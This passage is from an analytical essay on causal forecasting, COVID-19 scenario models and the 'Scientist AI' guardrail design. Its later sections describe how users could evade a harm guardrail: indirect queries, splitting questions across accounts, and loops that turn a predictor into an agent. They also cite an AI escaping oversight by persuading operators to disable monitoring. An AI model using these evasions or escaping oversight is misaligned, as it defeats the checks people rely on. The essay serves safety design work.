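On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published COVID-19 projections that became known as Report 9. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated people who could infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others. In the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", they projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

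This projection fixes two sets of decisions: what governments order and how people behave without orders. For both, the reference value is roughly life before the pandemic. The result was useful as a baseline for comparing policies. For Great Britain, the projections included:

| Policy | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing for people over 70, for three to four months | About 250,000 |
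| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone, with distancing switched on and off | 85,000–98,000 over two years |
| The same, with schools and universities also closing and reopening | 8,700–39,000 over two years |

The ranges depend on how many new intensive-care cases a week trigger the measures. Setting such a trigger is an intervention on a policy rather than on a single action, as is setting the council's rule of releasing water exactly when the season is wet. The measures in the second row would still have left demand for intensive care at least eight times capacity, which is why Ferguson and colleagues recommended the stricter measures. They also made the public's response an input to the projections, assuming, for example, that 50% of households would comply with quarantine and 75% of people over 70 with distancing.

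Later deaths could not directly test the figure of 510,000 because the conditions it assumed never occurred. Governments imposed restrictions, and Ferguson and colleagues thought people were highly likely to change their behaviour even without them. A death toll well below 510,000 could mean that these changes prevented deaths or that the model overestimated the danger, and the total alone is not enough to tell which. A fairer test would be to put the actual restrictions and contact patterns into the model and compare its output with the actual deaths.

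The baseline also can't show how many lives the restrictions saved. Suppose voluntary caution alone would have limited deaths to 300,000, and 100,000 people died under the restrictions. The restrictions then prevented 200,000 deaths, but subtracting 100,000 from the baseline of 510,000 gives 410,000.

A forecast of what will happen in an epidemic has to include how people respond to it. *Performative paternalism* (2025) describes how people may follow distancing advice more closely as conditions worsen, which can make a model that omits this response inaccurate. In a simple model that includes it, people might cut their contacts by 1% for every 10 deaths a day. If each case would otherwise infect 2.4 others, the epidemic stops growing once contacts fall by 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, which happens at about 580 deaths a day, ignoring delays and immunity. If people were twice as cautious, it would stop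 growing at about 290. Such a model may forecast deaths better, but its answer depends as much on public caution as on the virus, and caution may change as people tire of restrictions.

### How often the scenarios matched events

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub offers a better record of how such projections perform. Between February 2021 and November 2022, it published 14 rounds of projections from several modelling teams, usually with four scenarios in each. Many scenarios paired a low and a high assumption about something uncertain, such as how many people would get vaccinated. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) found that the actual value fell between the two assumptions for 14 of the 19 pairs they could check.

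Sorting their results by subject shows a difference:

| Subject of the assumption | Pairs checked | Pairs that contained the actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine uptake | 11 | 6 |
| Properties of variants, and waning immunity | 8 | 8 |

All five misses concerned uptake, which depends partly on people's decisions. The comparison is not quite fair because the United States keeps detailed vaccination records, whereas estimates of a variant's properties vary between studies. Howerton and colleagues could not check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures because they found no suitable data on how well people complied or how well the measures worked.

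In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios did not include became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Howerton and colleagues therefore judged the models mainly on the scenarios and weeks that stayed closest to reality, which made up 31% of the total. In these, the combined projection's 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for a typical single model. So the projections were overconfident even when their assumptions were roughly right, though combining models helped.

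This kind of evaluation tests one scenario at a time. A health department choosing whether to recommend a vaccine needs the difference between two scenarios, only one of which can happen. Howerton and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't assess how well the projections served for that comparison.

### What carries over to a general predictor

A general AI predictor could adopt several of these practices. It could give the usual-care and untreated answers separately and warn the user when the records contain no comparable untreated patients. Developers could score its conditional forecasts mainly where the conditions came about, as Howerton and colleagues did.

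Randomized trials could also provide a test that work on language models has so far lacked, one with real human decisions and known answers to do() questions. Developers could give a predictor ordinary hospital records and ask what the death rate would be if chance rather than doctors decided who got a treatment. They could then compare its answer with the result of a trial it had never seen. The trial and the records would need to cover similar patients, and a predictor that does well on medical treatments might not do well on decisions by companies or governments.

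The main difference is that the forecasters already knew where the human decisions were, so they did not have to find the agents in an unlabeled model. A transplant has a date in the patient's file, and a school closure is a public event. The forecasters chose which action to change and what to replace it with, and they did not model the doctors' goals. The doctors also had no reason to distort the predictions, unlike a dam operator whose insurance premium depends on a prediction.

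Even in medicine, knowing who the agents were was not enough to identify everything they had influenced. The pneumonia dataset had only 46 features, yet the original project noticed the effect of treatment on asthma but missed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain.

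## Arguments about use: questions that depend on what agents do

Forecasts that hold doctors' or governments' decisions fixed are usually useful. Someone could object that a general predictor is different, because most questions worth asking it are about people, and removing their influence would leave answers that nobody needs. Whether this is true depends on how the agents affect the outcome.

### No agent between cause and outcome

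Suppose a chemist asks whether a compound binds to a protein. In the simplest case, the share of protein molecules with the compound attached is

c / (c + K)

where c is the concentration of free compound and K is the concentration at which half the protein is occupied. At four times K, the share is 0.80. It stays at 0.80 whether the chemist wants a cure, a patent or a poison, so an intervention on the chemist's goal has nothing to change.

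Even for a question about molecules, a predictor needs a model of the people who report on them, because those people supply the evidence. Suppose one in ten similar compounds binds, and a laboratory test gives the right result 90% of the time. A single positive test then raises the probability of binding from 0.10 to 0.50. But a company that hopes to sell the compound might run the test up to three times and publish only a positive result. A compound that doesn't bind would get a published positive with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, so the right answer after seeing one is 0.29. A predictor that ignored the company's motive would answer 0.50.

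### An agent's choice as a nuisance

A pharmacologist wants to know whether a drug works if patients take it, but patients decide for themselves whether to do so. Suppose half of them are careful and half are careless, with these invented figures:

| Type of patient | Chance of taking the drug | Recovery with it | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Careless | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

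The drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for both types. In the records, 73% of patients who took it recovered, compared with 34% of those who didn't, because careful patients are more likely to take the drug and do better anyway. Removing the agents' influence makes the answer more useful here, because intervening on the patients' choice gives recovery rates of 65% with the drug and 45% without it, which is the correct 20-point difference.

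A health service deciding whether to prescribe the drug has to account for patients' choices, which the pharmacologist tries to exclude. Only 60% of patients would take the drug, so prescribing it raises the recovery rate by 0.12, from 0.45 to 0.57.

### An agent's choice as the matter asked about

Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors with equal deposits and fails if more than 300 withdraw their money in the same month. A damaging rumour spreads in one month in ten and starts a run half the time. In other months, a run starts with probability 0.01. The ordinary forecast of a run this month is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059.

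When the depositors' influence is removed, the answer again depends on what replaces their choices. There is no run if they all leave their money in the bank, but if each depositor tosses a coin to decide, about 500 withdraw and the bank almost certainly fails. Neither result shows whether the real depositors will start a run.

Such results do show how many withdrawals the bank could survive. A regulator may want to know this, but a depositor deciding whether to withdraw today also needs to know what the other depositors will do. The regulator could instead intervene on something that influences depositors, for example by asking how likely a run would be if the government insured their deposits, but answering that requires a model of how depositors think.

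Fornasiere and colleagues give examples of questions that Scientist AI should be able to answer. Most of them involve somebody's choices.

| Question | Whose choices matter | Effect of holding those choices fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Will this spacecraft reach orbit? | Almost nobody's after launch | Little change |
| Will this drug treat this lung disease? | Patients and doctors | Isolates the drug's own effect |
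| Will this policy reduce carbon emissions? | Firms and households | Removes much or all of the policy's effect |
| Will running this code create a security risk? | Attackers | Leaves only the damage the code does by itself |
| Will steering left avoid the child crossing the road? | The child | Assumes the child's next step |
| Will this action harm people? | Anyone who responds to it | Depends on the action |

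A fuel tax, for example, works largely by changing how much people drive and what they buy. If the predictor holds those decisions fixed, it will predict that the tax has no effect. So the objection applies to most questions of policy and safety, but not to much of natural science and medicine.

### Why a guardrail has to model users

A guardrail might have to answer the last three questions in the table. When the candidate output is an answer to a question, any harm usually comes from what the user does with that answer.

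Suppose a stranger asks where the dam's control software has a flaw. Without an answer, the probability that someone sabotages the dam this year is 0.001. If 2% of strangers who ask would attack the dam, and half of those attacks would succeed, releasing the answer raises the probability to about 0.011. This adds 2.4 to the log-odds of harm, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the answer.

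A guardrail built on the assumption that the user would read the answer and do nothing would estimate 0.001 in both cases and release the answer. It would make the same mistake if it modeled only well-meaning users instead of the real mix. Modeling users also prevents needless refusals. If only one in 10,000 of the dam's engineers would attempt sabotage, answering an engineer raises the probability to 0.00105 and the log-odds by 0.05.

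Larger-scale harms can also depend on people's decisions. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that escapes oversight by persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. Another of their examples is a series of plausible answers that together help one actor accumulate economic or political power.

They note that many answers, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a serious risk. Suppose ten answers to the same user each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5, which is under the threshold of 1. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which raises a 1% risk to 60%. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. With a budget of 1, each of the ten answers could add only 0.1.

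Whether the effects add up depends on how the user combines the answers. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the surrounding software would have to supply the user's history, which the 2026 design allows but doesn't require. Someone who spreads the questions over several accounts could still get around the budget.

### Who may ask about agents

Fornasiere and colleagues propose two rules for a public version of Scientist AI. Users could ask questions only in the wording that the training data reserves for facts, and they could not ask about the behaviour of agents, even though the guardrail needs to predict what people do. A second instance of Scientist AI would filter out questions that break these rules or whose answers would probably cause significant harm. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that the two rules may be enough.

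The rule about factual wording prevents users from asking the system to continue a text as a certain person would. But a user can still ask a factually worded question about a person, such as what an expert chemist in the user's position would in fact do to make LSD. The rule about agents prevents users from getting around the first rule in this way.

The limits in the essay apply to who can ask about agents, and the Predictor can still model them. This is compatible with the 2026 technical paper, in which Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to model other agents' planning and deception. When a member of the public asks about a chemical reaction, the filter can query the same Predictor about what that person is likely to do with the answer. The person sees only the answer or a refusal.

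The restriction does more harm the more broadly the filter applies it. If the filter rejects every question whose answer depends on what people do, the public can't ask about bank runs, epidemics or carbon policy, even though the essay uses a carbon policy to show what the system is for. Public-health agencies and financial regulators would probably need separate access, and citizens would then have no way to check the forecasts behind decisions that affect them.

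If the filter rejects only questions that mention agents, users can get the same information indirectly. Suppose the bank's cash falls below a certain level in every month with a run and in 1% of other months. A user asks for the probability that cash will fall below that level, without mentioning depositors, and gets 0.068. The user can then calculate the probability of a run as (0.068 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 0.06.

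The rule about agents also does not block every dangerous question. Someone could ask whether a given series of reactions produces LSD. That question is about chemistry, so only the filter's estimate of harm can stop it. The same estimate could also stop the question about the expert chemist. The rule about agents is more useful when no single question looks harmful, which can happen when someone uses the predictor's answers to run an agent.

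### Building an agent from answers

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. This would happen if a program repeatedly queried it about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carried out each answer, and added the new observations to the context before the next query.

At the dam, such a program could query the Predictor each day for what a profit-seeking operator would do and set the gates accordingly. The Predictor only makes honest predictions about profit-seekers, but a profit-seeker now runs the dam. The Predictor's lack of goals and memory doesn't prevent this, because the program's query specifies the goal and the program stores the record of past actions.

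Removing agents from the model, or forbidding questions about them, would stop a program from querying what a profit-seeker would do, but not from behaving like one. The program could instead query how much water the reservoir will hold under do(hold) and under do(release), and choose whichever action leaves more to sell. Planners need good answers to interventional questions, so a predictor that handles do() well is also more useful for building an agent.

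The guardrail is the main technical defence in the 2025 proposal, and Bengio and colleagues want it to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. They add that technical measures alone can't prevent these risks, and also call for laws and international treaties. The guardrail could miss the danger because each step may look routine. Holding water for one more day rarely floods a town, so the guardrail would have to detect that a program is repeating the question and predict the combined effect of all the steps.

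In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues don't try to rule out agents built around the Predictor. They want any agency a system needs to be in explicit software, where people can audit it and the guardrail can block its actions. But their bound on dangerous Predictors doesn't cover such systems, including a program that uses an honest Predictor to run the dam for profit.

### A plan that includes an agent

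Some critics of the 2025 proposal argue that a Scientist AI could lead people to build an agent even if no one sets up such a loop. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do the research as one of the steps. This could happen even if the system has no hidden goal, because an agent might be the fastest way to find a cure.

Suppose ordinary research has a 0.10 chance of finding a cure within 20 years. An autonomous AI researcher has a 0.40 chance of doing so, but also a 0.05 chance of causing a catastrophe. If someone asks for the plan most likely to succeed, the honest answer is to build the AI researcher.

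Defenders of the proposal reply that acting on a predictor's answers doesn't make it an agent. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so it adapts them to what people will do in response. If a hospital announced that it would reject any plan involving an AI agent, a system trying to get such an agent built might describe it as something else. The announcement wouldn't change an honest predictor's probability that a plan would work if carried out.

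This reply works well for forecasts but less well for plans. A user who asks for the plan most likely to cure cancer is selecting an answer by its consequences, even if every probability behind it is honest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that sampling plans with a high probability of success might resemble maximizing a reward, and that a goal that is hard to reach safely might lead to plans that exploit loopholes in the safety rules.

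The best protection in their design is again the guardrail, which would check the plan before release. Suppose readers would follow the plan with probability 0.3, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.05 if they do and 0.001 if they don't. Releasing the plan then raises the risk from 0.001 to 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0157. The log-odds rise by 2.8, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the plan. The guardrail works only if it predicts that people might follow the plan and that the agent would be dangerous. Evidence about the danger may be scarce because nobody has built such an agent yet.

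Users can also get much of the help they need without asking for a plan. The 2025 proposal describes a research cycle in which the system generates theories and suggests experiments to distinguish them. People then run the experiments and add the results to the data.

For example, suppose two theories of how a tumour grows are equally likely. In one possible experiment, the probability of a positive result is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second. In another, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.53 bits for the first experiment and 0.03 bits for the second, so the system would favour the first.

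This narrows the goal from curing cancer to learning about tumours, but it still selects experiments by their expected results. Bengio and colleagues recognize that an experiment might score well by tampering with the source of the information, and they want to exclude such experiments. They would also use the guardrail to reject dangerous or unethical ones. They also discuss using a narrower model that covers only the relevant science. A model that covers tumours but not AI would be much less likely to propose building an AI agent.

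### Reporting two forecasts

When a question depends partly on what an agent does, a predictor could give both its ordinary forecast and a forecast under a stated reference policy for the agent. The difference between the two shows how much the answer depends on whether the agent follows that policy.

| Question | Ordinary forecast | Reference policy | Forecast under that policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
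| What share of the protein will the compound occupy? | 0.80 | A machine mixes the same amounts | 0.80 | 0 |
| Will a patient recover after a prescription? | 0.57 | Every patient takes the drug | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Will there be a bank run this month? | 0.059 | Depositors ignore rumours | 0.01 | 0.049 |
| Will the town flood this season? | 0.10 | The operator protects the town | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The bank's managers learn that about five-sixths of the risk comes from how depositors react to rumours, so better communication might help more than extra cash. The town learns that half its flood risk would disappear if every operator wanted to protect it. They could not learn this from either forecast alone. Stating the policy also lets readers see what the predictor assumed and object to it.

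The 2026 guardrail already makes a comparison of this kind, between releasing an answer and withholding it. The system's own decision changes between the two cases, and in each the users respond as the Predictor expects. Reporting two forecasts would extend the method to other people's decisions but, as with any other intervention, it would be difficult to find the agent and choose the reference value.

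A small difference between the ordinary forecast and the forecast under a reference policy doesn't prove that the agent is unimportant. If half of all dam operators sought profit, the ordinary flood forecast would be 0.175. Setting the gates by coin flip would also give 0.175, so the difference would be zero, even though the risk is 0.05 with a protective operator and 0.30 with a profit-seeker. Using several reference policies would be more informative than using one, especially if the person choosing the policy has an interest in the result.

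Two forecasts also don't protect against slanted evidence. If the predictor wrongly treats the operator's report of a dry season as reliable, both forecasts will be zero, and the user might find their agreement reassuring. To reveal the problem, the predictor would also have to show how its forecasts would change without the operator's report.

The forecasts may also affect behaviour once people read them. Depositors who learn that most of the risk comes from other depositors' reactions might withdraw their money sooner. Someone who wants to flood the town learns that the operator is worth bribing. A program looking for the best way to reach a goal could request forecasts under many reference policies and carry out the policy that scores highest. A guardrail would therefore have to assess the two forecasts together, considering who will read them and what else that reader has asked.
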